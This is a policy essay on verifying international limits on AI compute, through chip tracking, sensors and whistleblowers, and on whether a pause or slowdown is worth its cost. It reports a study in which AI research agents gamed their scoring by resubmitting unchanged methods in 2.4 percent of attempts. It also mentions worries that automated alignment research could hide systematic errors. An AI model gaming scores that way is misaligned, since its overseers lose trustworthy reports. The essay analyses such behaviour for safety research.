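A crisis might force governments to move sooner. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., March 2026) examines how one could lead to global coordination and what governments should prepare beforehand. The possibility of a crisis is a good reason to draft standards now, even if nobody is ready to sign them. Mythos and the July attack were small crises of this kind, and they were followed by a dialogue between Washington and Beijing and an incident channel that may not be working yet. A worse incident might persuade both governments to accept real limits, provided they could recover from it.

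## Whether limits on AI development could be verified and enforced

If a crisis did persuade Washington and Beijing to accept real limits, each would want to know whether the other was complying. Some promises need little checking. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls for measures that prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation, and neither government would gain much by secretly breaking a promise like that. But a country that secretly broke a limit on frontier development could overtake the other, so such a limit would need verification that uncovers a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

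Most proposals rely on compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for it. AI also depends on data and algorithms, but people can easily copy and share those. Chips are physical, and thousands of them fill a building and use a lot of electricity, so a government can find them. It can also count the chips, measure what they can do and stop someone from buying them.

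Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments could follow every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre, and could halt production as a last resort. Very few companies can make these chips. The supply chain starts with ASML's machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make the processors that companies such as Nvidia design. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that each processor needs, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build the finished chips into servers, which AI developers and cloud companies install in data centres.

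The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, thinks arms control is the wrong template for AI. Arms control counts and caps weapons, but AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, chip factories and talent. The objection is strong against a treaty that counts dangerous models, since anyone can copy a model. It is weaker against one that counts chips, which are among the inputs the institute lists. But counting chips can't show whether they are being used to train a hacking system or to answer homework questions.

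### From chips to operations

The compute that goes into a training run is a simple product:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose 1,000 chips run at 40 percent utilisation for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. Each can do 10^15 operations a second, which is about right for an Nvidia H100:

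1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

With 100,000 chips, the same month gives about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Laws and proposals set their thresholds at very different points on this scale:

- The MIRI draft would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, so the run on 1,000 chips would just break it.
- The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties, such as testing and reporting incidents. The 1,000 chips would take over nine months to get there, and the 100,000 chips about three days.
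- California's law on frontier AI starts at 10^26 FLOP, as does New York's, which takes effect in January 2027. The run on 100,000 chips would just qualify.
- Two proposals from 2025, one by Anthony Aguirre and one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP. The 100,000 chips would need more than nine months for that.

A treaty would also have to define which kind of operation it counts, or the parties could disagree about whether anyone had broken it. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second when it works with less precise numbers. On the figures above, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while the MIRI team says two, presumably because it assumes lower precision.

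### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that owners use their declared chips as they say they do, and that nobody has large numbers of undeclared chips.

A chip register helps with both and needs no new technology. Manufacturers report every chip they sell, and owners report where they keep it. This should work well for new chips, but millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15 percent of the total to a particular site, although it was looking only for large sites. Governments could demand the missing addresses from known owners. They would have more trouble with the at least hundreds of thousands of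 chips whose owners nobody can name.

Registers can be wrong, so some proposals add a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

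Someone who wants to hide chips won't register them, so governments also need to look for them from outside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a way to do this without secret sources. Its researchers look for data centres in the news and in satellite images, then estimate each site's power and compute from those images, building permits and company statements.

Large computing clusters are much easier to detect than small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A cluster a tenth of that size can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above ten megawatts in his sample but missed all four of the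 smaller ones. That is a single study, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

Electricity records can also fail to reveal a data centre. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most businesses, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, so a determined government might power a secret site off the public grid. Governments can already use both electricity records and satellites, and satellites don't require the monitored country's permission.

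### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, check seals and cameras, and confirm that the required equipment is switched off. Governments could start such visits quickly if they agreed to them. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a running server what it is computing.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep records. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) The scheme has three steps:

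1. Now and then, each chip saves a copy of the part of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and check that retraining from the transcript would have produced the saved copy.

Inspectors can check a sample of a site's chips instead of all of them. If 1 percent of the chips took part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. The check covers the past few months and, if it works as intended, doesn't reveal the developer's model or data.

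Shavit presented the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Many chips already in use lack the security features the scheme requires, and each country would have to trust chips that the other might have tampered with. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices, outside the chips, that both countries could inspect. Network taps would record the data that chips send one another. Sensors would take measurements such as power use, and inspectors would check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips must have done. Some versions would fit existing data centres. But in July 2025 Baker and colleagues thought owners could probably get around all the hardware methods until researchers had made substantial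 progress.

Research since then has made partial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides can trust, though so far it is only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. At that accuracy, it would misclassify 500 of every 10,000 jobs. The figure also comes from owners who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody had systematically tested the software against owners who were. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200, including cases where someone hid training inside the ordinary work of answering users,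 but these cover only one chip on a test bench, and a data centre may have 100,000.

If sensors could measure the utilisation of 100,000 chips only to within one percentage point, the uncertainty in the total computation over a month would be 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice the MIRI draft's limit but only about a fortieth of California's threshold. In a large data centre, inspectors would therefore find a high limit much easier to enforce than a low one.

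In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think that a serious effort could make AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could allow this without exposing the secrets of states and companies. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In their summary of Plan A, a proposed US–China deal, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

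### People who might talk

Methods that rely on people are closer to ready. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, and many involve watching or questioning researchers. One is to station full-time auditors in the leading companies, much as Amodei proposes for evaluators. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors can read research plans and training code and ask why a model has suddenly improved, which gives them information that measuring power use can't provide. But they can work only at declared sites.

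Whistleblowers can expose other violations. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The SEC gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would offer the same share of fines to people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Informants in China would risk far more than losing their jobs, so Scher also mentions asylum for them and their families.

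How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a forbidden project and how loyal they are. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87 percent if 200 people know and 18 percent if 20 do. A government would choose its most loyal researchers, which would lower these odds. AI agents that take over research would lower them further, because fewer people would need to know.

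Intelligence agencies can also look for secret projects by intercepting messages, following money and recruiting spies. They don't need the other country's consent to do this, but they may be unable to publish what they find without exposing a source, so other governments have to take their word for it. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews agreed between countries, and other human sources, could be in use within a year.

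Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, say that no single method is foolproof but that several together can cover one another's gaps. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had an even chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, a violation would go undetected less than 2 percent of the time. But a secret site would have no taps or sensors, and nobody would ask to see its chips' records. If only whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence remained, a violation would go undetected 12.5 percent of the time.

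### When a smaller cluster is enough

Every verification method becomes less effective as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Suppose that training such a model today takes 10,000 H100s, a cluster that satellites can usually spot. If better algorithms keep cutting the requirement by two-thirds a year, as in the estimate the MIRI team cites, 1,000 chips would be enough in just over two years. In just over four, 100 would be enough, and they would fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would get more expensive, but both could still work.

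The research behind those improvements is even harder to detect. Scher cites a finding that developers came up with around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less compute than eight H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would still need a bigger cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and calls the figure speculative.

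Developers could also spread a training run over many small sites that each fall below the reporting limit. The MIRI draft forbids this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Splitting the run slows it because the sites have to exchange data over longer distances. It also involves more suppliers and staff who might notice something.

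A limit on pretraining alone would miss the later stages of training, which an estimate cited by Qian suggests now take more than half of some companies' training compute. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training would help with that, but not with finished models that do AI research, because a chip running a model for research looks much like one running it for customers. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know what a company's own agents were working on, so an auditor inside the company would probably be more useful than a sensor.

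Checking ever smaller clusters would mean monitoring more people. Sastry and colleagues want compute governance to leave small-scale computing alone, because monitoring it would threaten privacy and put too much power in a few hands. That exemption is fairly easy to respect while dangerous training needs 10,000 chips, but much harder once it needs ten. Negotiators might decide to limit only what they can check without too much intrusion. The 1963 nuclear test ban did this by leaving out underground tests, which War on the Rocks describes as the category that required intrusive verification. A treaty on large data centres would be useful for some years, but negotiators would have to admit that it would eventually stop being useful.

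### Smuggled chips and secret sites

Many chips have already evaded export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Smugglers often import the chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China, after which the company disappears.

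These figures don't show that China would cheat on a treaty, since it has never promised to respect American export controls. Under an agreement, China would have to declare the smuggled chips along with the rest, but the United States doesn't know how many there are. If China declared 660,000, American officials couldn't tell whether that was all of them or less than half.

Plan A's supporters are optimistic that limits could be verified and enforced. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that their owners could declare, and a secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. The remaining 1 percent would still be about 200,000 of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted. If someone managed to gather them in one place and each matched an H100, the chips could do 10^26 FLOP in about two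 weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### How long cheating could last

The formula gives the time a government would need to finish a forbidden training run, but nobody has measured how long it could hide one. The table uses H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation.

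| Chips | Power | From outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | An ordinary commercial building | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible to satellites | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Hard to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

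If inspectors check a declared data centre every three months, it could run a forbidden job for up to three months before anyone found the evidence. In that time, 100,000 chips could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP. Continuous monitoring could shorten the delay to days if the hardware existed. A hidden site with 10,000 chips might go undetected for months, or longer if its owner disguised the cooling equipment. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could go undetected for years unless someone disclosed it, and it could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in its first month.

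Whether such delays matter depends on the agreement. Suppose both countries have agreed to develop AI at half speed and one of them secretly continues at full speed. Six months of cheating would put it three months further ahead than if it had complied. The other country could probably tolerate that if it started with a comfortable lead. A project confined to a hidden site would gain less because it would have fewer chips.

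A halt can tolerate much less cheating than a slowdown. If secret researchers kept improving their algorithms threefold a year, as before the halt, a project with a thirtieth of the frontier's compute could match the halted frontier in about three years. It would take longer if the ban also slowed secret research. Inspectors would therefore need to find quite small projects to enforce a halt lasting decades, but could mostly watch the big data centres during a slowdown of a year or two.

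### What the United States enforces now

Export controls are the main form of compute governance that the United States already enforces, and Congress is close to tightening them. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to add the three export-control bills that Amodei supports to the annual defence act, the last approval they needed before going into the final text, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*:

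- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It would also try to keep Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in other countries.
- The MATCH Act would further limit the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML can sell to China.

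None of the measures was law in early December. But Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace he expected Trump to sign "almost anything" in this one because Trump wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). The head of an AI safety advocacy group, also interviewed, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

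The Chip Security Act seems to have become stricter as it moved through Congress. A House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that this version didn't require companies to install location trackers or remote shut-off switches, and accepted some of their existing security practices. The December version lets companies choose between tracking chips and monitoring inventory, so a company might still comply by keeping careful inventory records.

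Nvidia belongs to a group of companies that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits. The Commerce Department also issued a rule in November that begins to block Chinese companies from using large clusters of chips.

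Investigators have had some success against smugglers. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that they have hidden trackers in suspicious shipments. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. But Transformer describes the bureau enforcing the controls as extremely short of resources, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a great many chips got through.

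These measures could help an international agreement by giving governments practice at tracking chips. But they are meant only to show the US government where exported chips are. An agreement would also need to show China and other countries what American companies are doing with the much larger number of chips in the United States.

### After a violation

Some methods would prevent violations instead of detecting them. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can connect to one another, so that nobody can build a cluster large enough to violate the limits, and requiring several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips will run it. Both ideas depend on secure hardware that isn't widely available. Any remote switch would also attract hackers and give whoever held it a powerful weapon, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve its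 use.

A coalition that included the chipmakers could punish a country that broke the limits by refusing to sell it any more chips. That would hurt a country that was falling behind, but its existing chips would keep working for years, quite possibly long enough to finish the forbidden model. The United States and China could also disagree about whether a violation had happened. An unusual power reading or a missing chip may have an innocent explanation, and a government that wrongly accuses its rival could wreck the agreement.

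R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk to Beijing but not sign any agreement. It points out that treaties fail when a country leaves openly and starts building while the others are still constrained, or when it stays in and cheats. It argues that AI treaties are especially vulnerable to both because compliance is hard to verify and cheating takes few resources. Better inspections make cheating harder, but they can't stop a country from leaving openly. They can only ensure that the others find out at once and don't stay constrained for long.

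The threat of returning to full speed may be enough to enforce a slowdown. If the United States caught China developing AI at full speed, it could do the same, and China would have lost the American slowdown in exchange for a short head start. The threat is believable because American companies would want to speed up anyway. It is a much worse way to enforce a halt, because carrying it out would mean restarting the development that both countries had stopped for fear of losing control.

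## Whether the time gained would be worth its cost

Even a slowdown that everyone kept to would be a mistake if nobody used the time well, or if the delay did more harm than good. Supporters want the time for several purposes, some of which would take much longer than others. A few months would let defenders fix the software flaws a new model finds and let companies improve their security. Legislators usually need longer, and Britain doesn't expect an agreement on its Manchester Compact before November 2027. Voters also need time to decide whether they want superintelligence at all. The main purpose is alignment research, and nobody knows how long that would take to succeed.

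### What researchers can do in a few months

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report an Anthropic study in which AI agents did the research. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, such as deceiving users, flattering them and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, saw the model's score on several safety tests and tried again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

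The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, including on tests they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On average, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

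In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent in an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

Alignment researchers can make measurable progress in days. But if agents can fix a failure in three days, that failure is a poor reason to delay AI for a year. The case for a long delay rests on problems that nobody can measure well yet, which the study by Chen and colleagues doesn't cover. They point out that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method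 to get a higher score by chance, and didn't try very hard to hide it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes a more worrying possibility. Automated researchers could make systematic errors in the vague, hard-to-supervise parts of alignment research, and neither people nor other agents might notice. A company might then end a slowdown wrongly convinced that it had solved alignment. This suggests using much of the time gained for human checking. People reviewed very few of the records that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, and they could review many more without a scientific breakthrough.

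### What people lose by waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting for a better surgeon may be wise, but the patient could die in the meantime.

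At that rate, 62 million people die in a year. New treatments would need trials and factories, so they wouldn't save everyone immediately, but a year's delay would presumably push back the whole schedule. The larger uncertainty is whether superintelligence would bring such cures. A slowdown at the frontier also wouldn't delay every benefit, because people could still use today's AI and specialised systems in medicine.

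Delay also has an economic cost. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a future in which AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10. If that growth started a year late, people would be about 7 percent poorer at every later date than they would otherwise have been.

A delay can also concentrate power. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to the armed forces, which are less transparent, and make it easier for someone to use AI in a coup. A government that stopped companies but not itself could soon have the only frontier models. Amodei's outline for a law covers companies, so it would need an addition to prevent this.

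### Whether a pause would end in a jump

Some critics think a pause would increase the danger because AI would improve very suddenly once the pause ended. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave a well-known version of this existing argument in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. Most proposals at the time would have stopped the training of larger models but let chipmakers carry on. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, developers would get 16 times as much for their money after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty, and could use all of it at once.

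She thought a sudden jump after the pause would be dangerous because alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on each new model and correcting what goes wrong. The jump would leave them little time to do this, and during the pause they would have only old models to work with. Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, since chips would still become available faster than if there had been no pause.

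Belrose's figures are for long pauses. At the same rate, chips would improve by about a third in one year and three quarters in two. Better algorithms could add much more. If they cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after a two-year pause in large training runs that didn't restrict research, each dollar would buy about 16 times as much effective compute. Better chips alone would take ten years to produce the same gain.

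*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies that a pause would also slow the growth of this stockpile, known as an overhang. Companies would buy fewer chips and fund less research, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also need time to turn the stockpile into better models, because many of the steps must happen in order.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and a rapid catch-up followed. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and jet-powered cars set a series of records starting in 1963, though the records didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

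AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and that investors and talented people leave a field they think has no future. This is fairly reassuring about long bans. But AI companies already earn billions from their existing models, and if everyone expected training to resume in a year, the companies would probably keep building data centres.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that avoiding a pause would keep progress smooth. They argue in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* that a gradual increase in intelligence can suddenly have enormous effects, as it did when humans evolved. They also point out that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That makes Altman look insincere, but it doesn't show that Belrose was wrong.

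How much time a pause gains depends on how completely AI catches up. Suppose AI development pauses for two years, then takes six months to reach the level it would have reached without the pause:

- If dangerous AI was 18 months away, it arrives about ten months late. But developers make the last 18 months' worth of progress in less than four months.
- If dangerous AI was four years away, it arrives on the original date, and the pause has gained no time.

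If progress instead resumes at its old speed, dangerous AI arrives two years later than it otherwise would in both cases. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* predicts an outcome somewhere in between.

### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose the future is worth 1 if AI development goes well and 0 if there is a catastrophe. Without a delay, the probability of catastrophe is p0, so the future is worth 1 − p0 on average. A delay of T years changes the probability to p1 and costs a share c of the future's value each year, which leaves (1 − p1)(1 − cT). The delay is worthwhile if

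c < (p0 − p1) / (T(1 − p1))

The table shows the highest yearly cost at which a two-year delay would still be worthwhile, using made-up probabilities.

| Risk without the delay (p0) | Risk with the delay (p1) | Highest acceptable cost per year (c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 90% | 25% |
| 10% | 12% | None; the delay does harm even if it is free |

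Cutting the risk by five percentage points is worth much more if the risk is high. Lowering it from 95 to 90 percent doubles the chance of survival, whereas lowering it from 10 to 5 percent raises that chance by only about a twentieth. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should therefore accept a delay with very large downsides, even if it lowers the risk only a little.

The cost, c, depends on what counts as a loss:

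- If it is the deaths of people whom superintelligence would have saved, c is at most about 0.8 percent, because 62 million people are that share of the world's population.
- If it is income, Jones's figures imply about 1.2 percent at first. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so losing 7 percent of consumption costs about a sixth of 7 percent. The share falls as people get richer.
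- If it is one year of a civilisation that could last a million years, c is 0.0001 percent.

Adding deaths and income together gives about 2 percent. A delay that halves a 10 percent risk is worthwhile on any of these views. A delay that cuts it only to 9 percent is worthwhile on the long view but not for the sake of people alive today.

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on both the size of the danger and how much the delay would reduce it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could reduce it greatly, while the MIRI team thinks most of the reduction may take decades. Belrose thinks a pause would probably increase the risk, so in her view it wouldn't be worth any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could oppose a delay just because they think the risk without one, p0, is small.

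### How ethical assumptions change the answer

Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing extinction. If every doubling of income is equally good for people, society should use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If extra income loses value faster than that as people get richer (a risk aversion of 2, in economists' terms), society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. At a 2 percent yearly risk, society shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption. Jones says he made up these risk figures.

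With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than an average American's life today. No amount of money could then justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. But additional years of life don't lose their value the way additional money does, and Jones finds that people might rationally accept large risks if AI greatly reduced mortality.

*The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* is about how long to use a dangerous AI, not how long to wait for a safer one. Tom Houlden extended its model to cover pauses. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in his code. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it wasn't in the original.

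Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then be better for people alive today than never launching it, as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These limits are easy to misuse because they don't apply to a delay of a year or two, which would give up far less than never launching.

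*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also calculates how long to delay launch if safety improves during the wait. According to its tables, if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years when it starts at 50 percent. When the risk starts at 5 percent, the best choice is to launch at once.

These results depend on an assumption that overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom's model has 2.5 percent of people die every year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to only about 0.8 percent a year. At a 20 percent risk, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk, and the deaths in his model cancel that out almost exactly. Using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the best delay from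 eight months to about 11 years. This estimate is somewhat too long because today's population will die faster as it ages, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

Waiting would also hurt some people more than others. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year has far more to lose from a year's delay than a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance is below 0.1 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have the most to gain and the least time to wait.

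Nick Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of losing humanity's whole future. In a comment on the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't claim that considering only existing people was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered.

### Pausing now, pausing later or slowing steadily

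Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the dangerous capability quickly, then pausing before deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year.

On those figures, a 16-month pause at that point would cut a 20 percent risk to about 10 percent. If safety improves by only 5 percent a year before then, an earlier pause of the same length would cut the risk to about 19 percent. By the formula above, the later pause would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 8 percent a year, and the earlier one at up to about 1.2 percent.

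| | Pause now | Pause at a danger threshold | Steady pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way to gain a year | Stop for a year | Stop for a year once a model reaches the threshold | Work at half speed for two years |
| Models to study | Today's | The dangerous system itself | A series of stronger models |
| Jump afterwards | Larger if research continues during the pause | The same, starting from a more dangerous level | Probably small |
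| Main weakness | May use up the time before it is most valuable | People may miss the threshold or refuse to stop | Development never stops for long |

Waiting until the threshold to stop looks best in theory, but Bostrom's model assumes that a catastrophe can happen only when someone launches the system. The July attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test. A more dangerous system could cause a catastrophe while people were still studying it, especially if its developer was using it for research. People would also have to recognise the threshold and then stop. In a discussion of Bostrom's paper in his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that slowing down at the very end might make sense but was risky.

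A pause now would avoid much of that danger and, for the reasons Amodei gave, would be more useful than one in 2023 would have been. But a country that paused alone would use up a lead it might need later. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters.

Steady pacing suits people who share Belrose's worry, because researchers keep getting new models to learn from and there is less unused hardware to cause a jump in capabilities. It also lets more of AI's benefits arrive in the meantime. But it doesn't provide a long stop if a model turns out to be dangerous.

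Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would combine pacing with short pauses and cover the months in which Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest. If each new model's risk fell at his rate of 70 percent a year, a 90-day wait would cut it by about a quarter. Nobody would have to identify the danger threshold in advance. Ninety days may be too short to find failures that appear only in very long tasks, but the regulator could extend the wait if tests went badly.

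Bostrom's work supports making the length of the delay depend on test results. In one of his scenarios, adding safety tests lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three and cuts the risk from 15 to 11.5 percent. In another, good results let people launch two years sooner on average, with slightly more risk. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on them, so Amodei's plan would need officials willing to hold back a profitable model that failed.
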